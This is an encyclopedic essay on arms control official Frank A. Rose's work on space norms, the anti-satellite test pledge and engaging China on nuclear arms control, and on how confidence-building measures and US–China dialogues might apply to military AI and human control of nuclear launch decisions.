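# Frank A. Rose on arms control and military AI

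## Rose's career to 2018 and his work on norms for outer space

Frank A. Rose (born 1972) is an American arms control official. As Assistant Secretary of State, he ran the department's bureau for arms control, verification and compliance from December 2014 to January 2017. From 2021 to 2024 he was second in command at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains US nuclear warheads. Between the two posts he was a scholar at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. He specialised in missile defence, nuclear weapons and satellites, not artificial intelligence (AI). His methods still matter to the debate on military AI because governments that try to restrain it have to work out how to write rules for technology with both civilian and military uses, and how to check whether rivals are following them. Rose spent years on both problems in space policy.

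Rose grew up in Plymouth, Massachusetts. In an interview with Branca (2018), *Meet Frank Rose, new senior fellow in the Foreign Policy Program*, he recalled volunteering at seventeen for John Kerry's Senate re-election campaign and asking the candidate about missile defence and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Kerry retold the story twenty-five years later when, as Secretary of State, he swore Rose in. According to the curriculum vitae that Brookings published, Rose went on from the campaign to a junior job in Kerry's office, worked for a defence contractor, and took a master's degree in war studies in London. He worked at the Defense Department from 1999 to 2005, then on the staffs of the House intelligence and armed services committees. In June 2009 he became Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for space and defense policy, and held that post until his promotion in December 2014. During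 the same period, diplomats in Geneva began discussing autonomous weapons. Rose left government when the Obama administration ended, worked for the Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research centre for military space programmes, and joined Brookings in March 2018.

### Why a ban on space weapons is hard to write

Arms control is restraint on weapons or their use, agreed between states or adopted by one alone, and meant to make war less likely or less destructive. Its best-known form is the treaty with numerical limits, such as New START, which limited US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons from 2011 until it expired in February 2026. Such a treaty depends on verification, which means using inspections, satellites or data exchanges to check that a state keeps to the agreement. Where states cannot agree on limits, they can still take confidence-building measures, such as notifications,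 hotlines or visits, which make it less likely that one state misreads another. They can also build a norm, a shared expectation of how states should behave, which need not be legally binding. States have tried all of these on anti-satellite weapons, with very different results.

An anti-satellite weapon can be a missile fired from the ground, a laser, a jammer, a cyberattack or another satellite that manoeuvres close to its target. In 2008 Russia and China submitted to the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, a draft treaty that would ban placing weapons in outer space. The United States and its allies opposed it. Rose (2018) gave three reasons in *Safeguarding the Heavens*: the draft did not adequately define a weapon in space, nobody could effectively verify compliance, and it ignored ground-based anti-satellite weapons.

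The definition does not work for machines with two uses. A satellite built to dock with a broken one and repair it could also push a working one out of position. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) describes a similar overlap on the ground, where several missile defence technologies would also work against satellites. Dual use makes verification fail too, because a telescope can track a satellite but cannot establish its purpose. Because of the omission, the draft would have left legal the weapon that had most alarmed other governments, a ground-launched Chinese missile.

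These objections were sound, but they also suited the Bush administration, whose 2006 space policy, as Rose acknowledges, opposed any new legal regime that would limit US use of space. The Stimson Center, in *Shifting Out of Neutral*, faults Washington for rejecting the draft without offering an alternative.

A rule against tests that create debris avoids most of the difficulty, because it bans an event rather than an object. In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own satellites with a direct-ascent anti-satellite (DA-ASAT) missile, which flies straight up to its target. The Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* counts more than 3,500 trackable fragments from the test, of which over 2,500 were still in orbit eighteen years later. No state can hide such an event from the radars that track objects in orbit. When Russia destroyed an old Soviet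 satellite in November 2021, US Space Command announced the test and the Russian defence minister confirmed it, according to Project Ploughshares' *What kinetic ASAT testing tells us about space security governance*.

The missile that China launched on 23 July 2014, by contrast, hit nothing. China denied that the launch was an anti-satellite test. In *Strategic Stability in East Asia*, Rose (2014) told students in Nanjing that December that the United States had "high confidence" that it was. His audience had no debris to examine, so they had to rely on one government's word or the other's.

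The drawback of the debris rule is that a state may still build, deploy and practice with anti-satellite missiles, as long as it does not break up a satellite.

### What Rose negotiated

Rose's work on norms for outer space began with voluntary measures. In *Space Security*, a speech given at Herzliya in Israel, Rose (2012) described confidence-building measures as ways for governments to share information "with the aim of creating mutual understanding and reducing tensions". The most ambitious of these was the International Code of Conduct for Outer Space Activities, a non-binding text that the European Union had introduced in 2008 to reduce debris and make operations in orbit more transparent. Twelve days before the speech, the United States had announced that it would help develop the Code. Rose said it would sign only if the Code enhanced the security of the United States and its allies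 and did not hamper American use of space, including for national security.

The Code collapsed in 2015, and Rose later blamed the EU's handling of it. In his view, the EU had not won over Russia and China early enough. He thought Russia might have accepted the text as a step toward a treaty, and that China would then probably have followed. He also faulted the EU for neglecting other countries, since officials from several of them told him that it had never consulted them.

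Mallory Stewart, a State Department official who worked on the same issue, explained the failure differently. According to the Arms Control Association's *Space Code Process Called ‘Unsuccessful’* (2016), she cited the lack of agreement on basic terms, such as what counts as a space weapon or as peaceful use. The two accounts may both be true. If Rose is right, better diplomacy might have saved the Code. Stewart's account is more discouraging for voluntary rules in general, because it would mean that even a non-binding text can fail over the same definitions that defeated the treaty.

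Rose was the US member of the UN's expert group on transparency and confidence-building measures in space. In 2013 the group, with Russia and China taking part, adopted a report by consensus. It asked states to publish their space policies, give notice of risky activities, share tracking data, follow the UN's 2007 guidelines on limiting debris, and open launch sites to visitors. The United States, Russia and China then jointly sponsored a General Assembly resolution on space security for the first time. Rose gave much of the credit to earlier private talks in which Washington and Moscow had found common ground. Dickey and Gleason (2024) describe states' implementation of the report as mixed, and a later expert group on preventing an arms race in space ended without consensus in 2019.

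The steps with China were smaller and more practical. The US military used to send warnings of possible collisions with Chinese satellites through the Foreign Ministry in Beijing, which was slow. In 2015 the two countries opened a direct link between the US space operations centre in California and its Chinese counterpart. The first US–China Space Security Talks followed in May 2016 and covered debris and the risk of miscalculation. Rose (2019) says in *America in space*, his testimony to the House Science Committee, that he chaired them with an official from the Chinese Foreign Ministry. Before the second round that December, the two presidents' staffs issued a joint fact sheet promising to work together against debris.

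Rose made only modest claims for the fact sheet. He argued that each such statement adds to an expectation that states do not create debris, and that this expectation leads naturally to one against weapons that work by creating it. The security talks appeared to have lapsed by the time he testified in March 2019, and he asked Congress to press for their return.

Rose presented norms as a complement to military strength. At a U.S. House hearing, a congressman who doubted that China understood anything except leverage asked whether it responded more to dialogue or to military capability. Rose answered that the United States needed "solid military capabilities to ensure we have successful dialog". He recommended to another member that norms be combined with satellite systems better able to withstand attack, reasoning that Russia and China were building anti-satellite weapons because they saw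 an American weakness.

Two weeks after the hearing, on 27 March 2019, India shot down one of its own satellites. Axios (2019) reported that the test created hundreds of pieces of debris and that the head of NASA warned it had increased the risk to the International Space Station. Rose had told the committee that the UN debris guidelines had helped to create a "strong international norm" against such acts. Given the Indian test and a Russian one in 2021, "strong" looks like an overstatement. But India struck its target at about 300 kilometres, where air drag clears debris far sooner than at 865 kilometres, the altitude of the Chinese test, so the norm may have influenced how India carried out the test even though it didn't prevent it.

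### The pledge of 2022 and its limits

In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. Rose had by then moved to the nuclear agency, so he should not be credited with the pledge, but it took the form he had recommended four years earlier. It was voluntary, limited to conduct and tied to debris. His former bureau called the commitment "verifiable and attributable by many parties", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022). The article reports sixteen destructive tests since 1968, which had left more than 6,300 pieces of debris.

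Canada, New Zealand, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and South Korea joined the pledge within six months, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). By 2025 the Secure World Foundation counted 37 participating countries besides the United States. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on all states to refrain from such tests. SpaceNews reported the vote as 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions. China and Russia voted against and India abstained. Those three are the only states besides the United States that have carried out such a test, and none of them has taken the pledge. In 2018 Rose had listed agreement among all the major space powers as a condition of success, and the pledge does not meet that condition.

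Nobody has destroyed a satellite with a missile since November 2021. That is encouraging but little proof that pledges against such tests work, since eleven years passed without one between the American intercept of 2008 and the Indian test of 2019, when no pledge was in force. The American commitment is also only a policy, and the Lowy Institute notes in *Golden Dome* that Congress has never written it into statute.

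On 14 September 2026 the US Air Force Secretary, Troy Meink, said that the United States "now has on-orbit space control weapons" but declined to describe them. Smith (2026), in *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons*, quotes Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, who guessed that he might mean jammers, which create no debris. The Arms Control Association, in *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026), notes that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit but not other kinds. A jammer would not violate that treaty or the 2022 pledge.

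In October, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told a UN committee that voluntary rules had proved unable to stop the weaponisation of space and that states should negotiate on the Chinese–Russian draft (Xinhua, *中国裁军大使呼吁防止外空军备竞赛和武器化*, 2026). Li was right about the limits of the voluntary rule, but Rose had never expected it to prevent weaponisation. In his 2018 brief, Rose called that goal impractical and advised the United States to work on debris and miscalculation.

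It is also unclear whether the treaty would have done better. According to Arete News' *U.S. and Chinese space weapons tests raise arms control stakes* (2026), the US commander in the Pacific said on 5 December that China had used a weapon from space for the first time and had tried to conceal it. He is an interested party, but if he is correct, China has secretly done something close to what its own draft treaty is meant to prevent. Rose's worry about verification concerned this kind of secret violation, although the United States evidently detected this one.

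### Whether military AI has the same features

Rose did not compare space and AI in his 2018 brief or his 2019 testimony. He came closest in the interview with Branca, where he named AI among the disruptive technologies that he considered the most important issue of the day. He said that in one of his projects he was asking whether "rules of the road or norms of behavior" could help manage new technologies internationally, but he did not offer an answer. Applying his reasoning about satellites to military AI is therefore an inference, and the result is mixed.

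Military AI most clearly lacks conduct that outsiders can observe. Whether a drone chose its own target or a soldier approved the strike depends on software and procedures that radar cannot detect and the drone's owner can change overnight. In this respect, AI is more like a jammer in orbit than a shattered satellite. The debris rule avoided this problem by covering an event that outsiders could observe. A similar AI rule might forbid uncrewed aircraft or ships from coming within a set distance of crewed ones. Other states could check compliance, but the rule would not regulate the software, just as the debris rule does not regulate the missile.

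The harm from military AI is also less evenly shared than the harm from space debris. Debris threatens the state that created it for decades, even in peacetime, and Rose often pointed out that fragments from China's 2007 test had passed close to Chinese satellites hundreds of times. A faulty targeting system mostly hurts the people it is aimed at and those near them. The argument for shared harm is strongest for nuclear command and control, the people, procedures and systems through which leaders receive warning of attack and order or withhold nuclear use. A false alarm there could start a war that neither side wants. But that danger is a probability that can't be documented the way debris can, and each government can persuade itself that its own system is the reliable one.

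Only four states have destroyed a satellite in a test, because few can build the missile needed. Far more states, companies and armed groups can obtain useful military AI, much of which comes from commercial software. Nuclear command and control is again the exception, since it concerns only the nine nuclear-armed states.

Restraint in space also required states to give up little. The Federation of American Scientists argues in *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* that these tests gain a state little, and the United States had not conducted one for fourteen years when it renounced them. Armed forces that expect AI to speed up their intelligence and targeting would give up a good deal more by accepting limits on it.

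## Rose's proposals at Brookings, 2018–2021

In April 2019 the Trump administration announced that it would try to bring China into nuclear arms control, which Washington had until then conducted mainly with Moscow. Rose thought this was the right objective but saw little sign that anyone had prepared for it. He set out his approach in a speech in Helsinki and then in a Brookings article, *Bringing China into the fold on arms control and strategic stability issues*.

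The article starts from strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first or to race for more weapons. During the Cold War, this depended on two states and one kind of weapon. Rose argued that this had changed because China had become a major military power and new weapons could disable the satellites and computer networks on which armed forces depend. He named anti-satellite and cyber weapons as emerging technologies but did not mention AI.

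His main example was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which barred the United States and Russia from having ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It had ended that August, after the United States accused Russia of violating it. Rose pointed out that even if Russia had returned to compliance, China could have kept building unlimited numbers of these missiles, which it was counting on to threaten American bases and aircraft carriers in the western Pacific.

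Rose rejected the idea of bringing China into New START. Senator Tom Cotton had reportedly said that the United States should extend the treaty only if China joined. At a panel he moderated in March 2019, Brookings' *The End of an Era?* (2019), Rose told the audience, "That's just not going to happen." Chinese officials had ruled it out, and the arsenals were too unequal. A common ceiling at the American and Russian level would have allowed China to multiply its force, while one near the Chinese level would have required the United States and Russia to scrap most of theirs.

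Rose recommended both deterrence and dialogue. For deterrence he wanted new nuclear submarines, bombers and missiles, satellites and networks that could better withstand attack, more conventional strike weapons on aircraft and ships in Asia, and closer alliances. Dialogue would take years of steady attention, which he thought the administration had not given it. These two aims may conflict. At the March panel Pranay Vaddi, a former State Department official, said that American advances in conventional precision strike and missile defence might lead China to doubt that its small nuclear force was enough. More strike weapons in Asia would presumably strengthen that doubt.

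### His estimate of China's arsenal

Rose based his advice partly on an estimate of what China was building. He wrote that there was "no evidence to suggest" that China sought parity with the United States or wanted more than a minimum deterrent, a force just large enough to retaliate after an attack. He saw its new road-mobile and submarine-launched missiles as attempts to make a small force harder to destroy. But he also quoted Robert Ashley, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, who expected China to at least double its stockpile within a decade. Rose replied that China had the means to expand, and that its choice would depend on whether it thought enough of its weapons would survive a first strike and get past American missile defences.

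Ashley turned out to be closer to the truth. Edelman and Miller told the Senate Armed Services Committee in their *Joint Prepared Statement and Opening Remarks* that experts had put the arsenal at roughly 200 warheads for many years and that it had since reached about 350. CSIS's *Parading China's Nuclear Arsenal Out of the Shadows* put it at 600 after China's military parade in September 2025. If the stockpile was still near 200 in 2019, it tripled in six years.

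Rose changed his mind too. In March 2024, as the second-ranking official of the nuclear agency, he said in a public conversation at Brookings, *Delivering on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), that China "appears to be abandoning its historic minimum deterrence posture". He cited hundreds of missile silos built in the previous three years and a projection of about 1,500 warheads by 2035. He was speaking for the administration and the projection was official, but independent researchers had found the silos in commercial satellite images in 2021. His 2019 statement was therefore defensible when he made it, and it held for about two years.

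His explanation of Chinese motives has held up better than his estimate, although nobody has confirmed it. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) treats China's reasons for expanding its arsenal as still uncertain after its missile test over the Pacific in July 2026. If China feared for its ability to retaliate, the build-up follows from Rose's reasoning, and the American "Golden Dome" missile defence plan of January 2025 will have added to that fear. But the plan cannot have caused China to build the silos, which it dug years earlier. It is also unclear whether China seeks parity. A stockpile of 1,500 warheads would be far below the American total of about 4,000 but close to the 1,550 deployed strategic warheads that New START allowed each side.

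The build-up weakens one of Rose's reasons for keeping China out of a treaty with numerical limits, because the arsenals are becoming less unequal. Kroenig and Marine (2026) use the same projection of 1,500 warheads in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control* to argue that agreements between the United States and Russia alone are now inadequate.

### Six measures for engaging China

Rose proposed six measures as groundwork. None would have limited any weapon, and he conceded that China might not accept them all.

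Bilateral talks on strategic stability would require the least, only officials with the authority to speak frankly. Each side would learn how the other thinks about using nuclear weapons and what it fears, without either disclosing numbers or locations. Even so, China has been reluctant. In 2024 Rose said that Beijing had "shown no interest" in such discussions, which slightly overstated the case, since the two governments had held arms control talks the year before. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?*, the Americans wanted to manage competition, while the Chinese stressed cooperation. Heinrichs (2025) recounts in *How US Should Respond After China Rejects Trump Nuclear Talks* that China then turned down President Trump's offer to discuss nuclear reductions.

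A missile notification agreement would require each state to notify the other before launching a ballistic missile. The United States and the Soviet Union made such an agreement in 1988, requiring at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. A notice reveals part of a state's test schedule but very little about the missile, and it makes the other side less likely to mistake a test for an attack.

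Such notices need a reliable channel, so Rose proposed linking the US Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, the State Department office that exchanges them with Moscow, to a similar body in China. Beijing would have to staff an office around the clock and let it pass on urgent messages without waiting for permission. At the March panel, Vaddi had suggested a centre in Beijing. The link would not by itself reveal any information, and China had already accepted a similar one in 2015, when a direct line opened between the two countries' space operations centres.

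Rose also wanted to invite China to observe a New START inspection. Lynn Rusten, who had worked on the treaty at the State Department, told the panel that each side carried out eighteen on-site inspections a year and could confirm how many warheads a deployed missile carried. Chinese observers would have seen how two rivals check that number without revealing the weapon's design. Russia would have had to agree to the visit. Because China would not have had to show anything of its own, Washington would have learned nothing about Chinese forces.

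This measure is no longer possible because inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed, and the treaty has expired. Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported in October that the Trump administration was pressing for visits in both directions. Such visits would require much more of China than Rose's proposal did, because China would have to open a nuclear site to Americans.

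Besides a return to the bilateral space norms he had worked on in government, Rose proposed talks among the United States, Russia and China, or among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. He had chaired a seminar of the five on strategic stability near the end of the Obama administration and told the panel that he went in with very low expectations and "was pleasantly surprised". But he found that meetings of the five soon drifted to the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries, and he thought a group of three would stay on its members' own forces. The smaller group would leave out Britain and France, a drawback he did not discuss. Amy Woolf of the Congressional Research Service noted at the same event that Russia wanted limits on British and French weapons as well.

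Woolf doubted that the choice of forum mattered much. She said governments lacked the political will to talk in any of them. Williams (2026) wrote in November, in *Trilateral “Denuclearization”*, that the Trump administration wanted denuclearisation on the agenda of possible talks with the Russian and Chinese presidents. She advised using any such meeting to lay the groundwork for three-way arms control, roughly as Rose had advised seven years earlier.

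### What Rose said about AI

Rose said very little about AI in these years. In the 2018 interview with Branca, he named it among the disruptive technologies that concerned him. At the March 2019 panel, he listed it with cyber and outer space and, as moderator, asked Michaela Dodge of the Heritage Foundation whether strategic arms control could be effective "without taking into account these new and emerging technologies". His later comments suggest that his own answer was no. He concluded that nobody could think about nuclear weapons in isolation from space and cyber, but did not mention AI.

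He then recalled *Russian and Chinese Nuclear Arsenals*, his June 2018 testimony to a House foreign affairs subcommittee. He said about half of it had dealt with matters such as offensive cyber weapons, the threat to nuclear command and control, space systems and other emerging technologies.

The transcript also attributes a longer comment on AI to Rose, but the speaker was almost certainly Vaddi. The comment begins with "Pranay, just briefly", which was Rose calling on Vaddi, and the next speaker listed is Rose again, moving on to a new question. The speaker says he cannot fit AI or cyber into a framework like New START. He would rather limit the harmful results of using such tools, and he suggests an understanding that states will not attack one another's early-warning systems. Rose had a similar preference for rules about conduct in space, but the comment isn't evidence of what he thought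 about AI.

No other statement by Rose on AI from before July 2021 has been found. None at all has been found on AI in nuclear command and control or on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. He lectured on the future of arms control at the Livermore weapons laboratory in December 2020, but no text appears to be public.

### Measures for AI and the problem of checking them

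Readers must therefore infer how Rose's measures would work for AI, and launch notification shows the difficulty. Suppose China tells the United States it will test a missile on Tuesday. American satellites detect the heat of the engines soon after launch, and analysts compare the time, place and direction with the notice. The satellites would also detect a launch that China had not announced, so if no notice comes and they detect nothing, China has probably launched nothing.

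The two countries could promise to announce any software change that lets an armed drone attack without human approval. An engineer can load the new program in a hangar, and the aircraft looks the same afterwards, so if no notice comes, the other side cannot tell whether the owner has kept the promise. A visit would not help much, since the owner could show inspectors one version and install another after they left.

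In January 2021 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, published *AI and International Stability*, in which Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz presented a set of confidence-building measures designed for AI but did not address arms control itself. Scharre returned to arms control with Megan Lamberth in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022).

Some of the CNAS measures resemble Rose's proposals. Scharre and Horowitz suggested talks between armed forces, advance information about autonomous systems deployed in disputed areas, and a hotline for incidents involving them. They also recommended Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts and former officials of different countries. These talks are easy to hold but limited in what they can achieve, because they don't commit governments to anything.

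Other measures address a weakness of machine learning that has no close parallel in missile notification. A system can do well in trials and then fail in conditions its training data did not cover, and a government that fears falling behind may cut the trials short. CNAS therefore proposed that states explain publicly how they test military AI, agree on common standards, and share civilian research on safety. But better testing also makes an adversary's weapons more effective, so each government would have to decide whether it would rather face a reliable enemy system or one that might start a fight by accident.

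The most developed proposal is an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules against dangerous manoeuvres by their ships. Under it, uncrewed ships and aircraft might, for example, fire only after being fired on. States could also mark vehicles with lights or radio signals to show how autonomous they were, or keep them out of agreed areas. Both additions have obvious problems, because a state can mark a vehicle falsely and the ownership of the places where an exclusion zone would be most useful is often disputed.

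There was some Chinese interest. In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, had called for confidence-building measures with the United States that would include military AI, and he too cited the 1972 agreement. But air and sea incidents between the two countries had continued despite the agreements they signed on such encounters in 1998 and 2014.

CNAS proposed that humans control every decision to launch nuclear weapons and that states not put these weapons on uncrewed submarines or aircraft designed to return to base. As far as Scharre and Horowitz knew, no state had deployed such a craft.

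The usual objection to limits on AI is that nobody can verify them. Scharre and Horowitz accepted this premise, calling it "a major hurdle" that outsiders cannot readily inspect the programming of an autonomous system. A government that suspects its rivals of cheating has reason to keep its own options open, and one that complies may end up weaker. They thought this risk was greater for democracies, because their bureaucracies tend to carry out the agreements their governments sign.

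One reply is to regulate behaviour that others can observe, as the debris rule does in space. Other navies can see whether an uncrewed ship opens fire first or enters a forbidden area. Such rules suit encounters at sea and in the air during peacetime or a crisis, but they do not cover software that recommends targets or interprets warning data inside a headquarters, where foreign sensors cannot detect it. They also might not survive a war. CNAS recalled that the old rules for attacking merchant ships collapsed in the First World War because submarines that surfaced to obey them risked being sunk.

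The other reply is that a state may want some limits regardless of what its rivals do. In 2019 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI centre, rejected automated nuclear retaliation and called the launch of nuclear weapons "the ultimate human decision". If the United States would keep humans in control anyway, it loses little by promising to do so, even if another state breaks the same promise.

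This second argument is sound, but it favours pledges that change little. The states with the most reason to refuse or cheat are those that fear losing their leaders in a first strike. The Soviet Union reportedly built a partly automated retaliation system, Perimeter, in case that happened. Scharre and Horowitz acknowledged the problem and noted that banning such systems could increase the pressure to launch early on a false alarm. An unverified promise may still be useful, because officials who want to keep humans in control can cite it against colleagues who do not.

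Perry World House, which Horowitz directed when he co-wrote the CNAS study, is more optimistic. It considers the intersection of AI and nuclear weapons potentially more promising for agreement than other areas of either field, and it thinks the usual obstacles are overstated. Armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement made now could remain relevant for years. Because much of AI comes from private companies, some of the standards for testing it are already public, and governments could refer to them more easily than to classified programmes. That would help governments agree on what to test, but each would still have to take its rivals' word that they had done the testing.

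## Talks and commitments on military AI, 2019–2026

In October 2019, while Rose was a scholar there, Brookings opened a track II dialogue on military AI with Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, recalled in the 2025 Brookings webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* that Brookings had approached Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who chaired CISS, after a conference session on AI that July. Chris Meserole, who helped launch the talks on the American side, said at the webinar that he had feared an arms race between two governments that barely trusted each other and hardly communicated about AI. He believed norms on nuclear weapons had begun between two powers and then spread to others, and he hoped norms on AI would do the same.

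No source names Rose as a participant in the dialogue. He would have been a natural choice, since he co-directed Brookings' centre for security, strategy and technology, according to the Department of Energy, and the first four rounds took place before he returned to government in August 2021. But published accounts name John Allen, a retired general who was then president of Brookings, as the leader of the American team, and later accounts mention the China specialist Ryan Hass and the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl. *The Second Session of “China-US AI Security Dialogue” Held in Munich* (Huang, 2020) lists the Chinese scholars but not the Americans. Rose may have attended, but there is no basis for crediting him with anything the dialogue produced.

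### What the two teams agreed

The teams met three times in the first year and kept their findings confidential until December 2020, when their leaders published a pair of essays. In *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020), Allen set out four subjects. One was off-limits targets, or whether states should bar AI-enabled weapons from attacking certain targets or operating in certain regions. Another was the use of proportionality and human oversight to avoid unintended escalation. The third was off-limits data. The teams considered limits on the data used to train weapons and asked whether countries should promise not to corrupt one another's training data, since a system trained on corrupted data might mistake civilian targets for military ones. The last subject was what the United States and China should do to build international norms.

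Both teams affirmed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, particularly the duties to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid disproportionate harm. They agreed that such weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control", and that the talks should continue. These commitments were modest, because both countries already had the legal obligations and "oversight or control" is loose enough to suit both a government that wants a person to approve each attack and one that does not.

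Fu went further in her essay, writing that both sides thought countries should prohibit decision-support systems "not cognizant of responsibility or risk". Allen reported no such agreement, and the American team is unlikely to have accepted that wording. No software has a sense of responsibility, so the prohibition, read literally, would cover every decision-support system, including ones that both armed forces were developing.

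The Chinese team also proposed five levels of autonomy for weapons: semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated. The scheme resembles the one engineers use for self-driving cars, and would let negotiators set different rules for each level instead of arguing over a single definition of an autonomous weapon. But an operator may be able to switch a drone between levels in flight. The levels also don't account for what a weapon attacks or where, so a highly automated gun that shoots down incoming missiles may be less dangerous than a partially automated system that selects people as targets.

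According to CISS (2020), participants in the third round generally agreed that the two countries should set up a mechanism for managing crises that involve AI. The governments announced something similar almost six years later.

Later rounds dealt more with terminology. According to CISS, the teams compared their definitions of key terms in October 2021 and worked through five hypothetical crises involving autonomous systems. In August 2024 they published glossaries. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that each team wrote its own so that the other could see precisely what it meant. The teams had still not agreed on common definitions by October 2025, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025).

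By June 2026 the dialogue had held 14 rounds and produced three reports on terminology, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. Members of both delegations had also written about how to govern military AI. One member, Melanie Sisson of Brookings, observed that there is no accepted way to estimate the likelihood of any kind of AI-related military crisis. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao quotes her and adds that confidence-building measures will require the two countries to move beyond the security dilemma, in which each side's precautions look threatening to the other.

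Kahl said in January 2025 that the dialogue had revealed a shared aim of keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, and that he was proud the two presidents had since endorsed it. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helped pay for the talks, traced the presidents' agreement to the glossary. The timing fits, because the glossaries appeared three months before the agreement. But the United States had already committed to human control in 2022, so the experts could have influenced at most China's decision to say the same, and nobody has shown that they did. Their clearest contribution was to keep some contact going when the two governments held no official talks on AI, which began only in 2024.

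### The official talks

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI and its international governance. Sun Chenghao of CISS writes in the June 2026 collection that the meeting made AI a "standing item" between the governments. That seems overstated, since the introduction to the same collection describes the dialogue agreed in May 2026 as a resumption.

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The commitment is not legally binding, but China made it even though, as Rose had complained that March, it was refusing to discuss strategic stability. Agreeing was probably easier because China did not have to disclose anything about its forces.

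AI remained on the agenda between the United States and China after the change of American president. After Donald Trump and Xi met in Busan in 2025, both sides said they would pursue cooperation on AI, and in Beijing in May 2026 they agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue. The details came in September, before and during Xi's visit to Washington. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, recounts that American officials first proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security at a meeting between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng.

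The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents. China described the summit in more general terms, saying that the two countries could continue their dialogue and that AI "must be kept under human control". That phrase is far broader but much less precise than the Lima sentence. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November 2026, and it had not yet taken place when Lonergan wrote on November 6.

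Lonergan classes these steps as confidence-building measures because they limit nothing and include no means of enforcement or verification. The incident channel resembles the link between risk reduction centres that Rose proposed in 2019, but it would be harder to use. Two governments can easily agree on what a missile launch is, but they would have to decide whether an "incident" includes a drone that strays across a border, a program that breaks into a foreign network or a model that behaves oddly in a test. A government would also have to report its own failures, including some that the other side would never have noticed. Governments would therefore be most likely to use the channel after an accident that is already visible, to explain that it was not an attack, and it would still be worth having for that purpose.

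### What the Lima statement leaves open

The Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but a leader bases that decision on information that other people and machines prepare. Suppose satellites detect several sources of heat above a rival's missile fields. One program classifies them as launches, another compares them with recent troop movements and estimates the chance that an attack has begun, and a third drafts options for the president. If the country plans to launch before incoming warheads arrive, the president may have only minutes to choose. A human would still control the decision, as the statement requires, even if the first program had mistaken something harmless for a launch and everything that followed relied on that error.

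Jack Shanahan, the retired general who rejected automated retaliation in 2019, has examined this gap. American doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making the decision and directing the forces to carry it out. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for these functions. Many ordinary sensors and intelligence networks also feed into them. A leader may therefore not know that AI has shaped a warning or a recommendation. Shanahan also worries about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, which he expects to be worst when people are frightened and short of time.

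In a 2022 United Nations paper, the United States, Britain and France made a broader commitment than Biden and Xi did in 2024. The three countries promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" seems to cover early warning and advice, although the paper did not mention AI. Shanahan notes that the State Department put nearly the same sentence into a draft of its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and then removed it. The final declaration does not mention nuclear weapons.

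The narrower wording is defensible. Shanahan acknowledges that AI might improve early warning, and a system that raised fewer false alarms would make war by mistake less likely. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in these systems is unrealistic. He suggests identifying the risk at each step of nuclear decision-making and agreeing where to draw a red line. This looks like the most useful next task for the new dialogue, though each side would have to describe procedures it normally keeps secret.

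Sun also proposes that China and the United States persuade Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle of human control. Britain and France had already done so in the 2022 paper, but Russia had not.

Armed forces are pursuing military uses of AI without waiting for an agreement. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to integrate AI directly into nuclear command and control. That is hard to reconcile with testimony he quotes in the same article, in which the head of US Strategic Command said his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making". TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* reports that Air Force and Space Force officials want AI to speed up decisions and the delivery of orders, while keeping humans "in or at least on the loop". A person in the loop has to approve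 an action, while a person on the loop supervises and can step in, which is a weaker safeguard when there are only minutes to do so.

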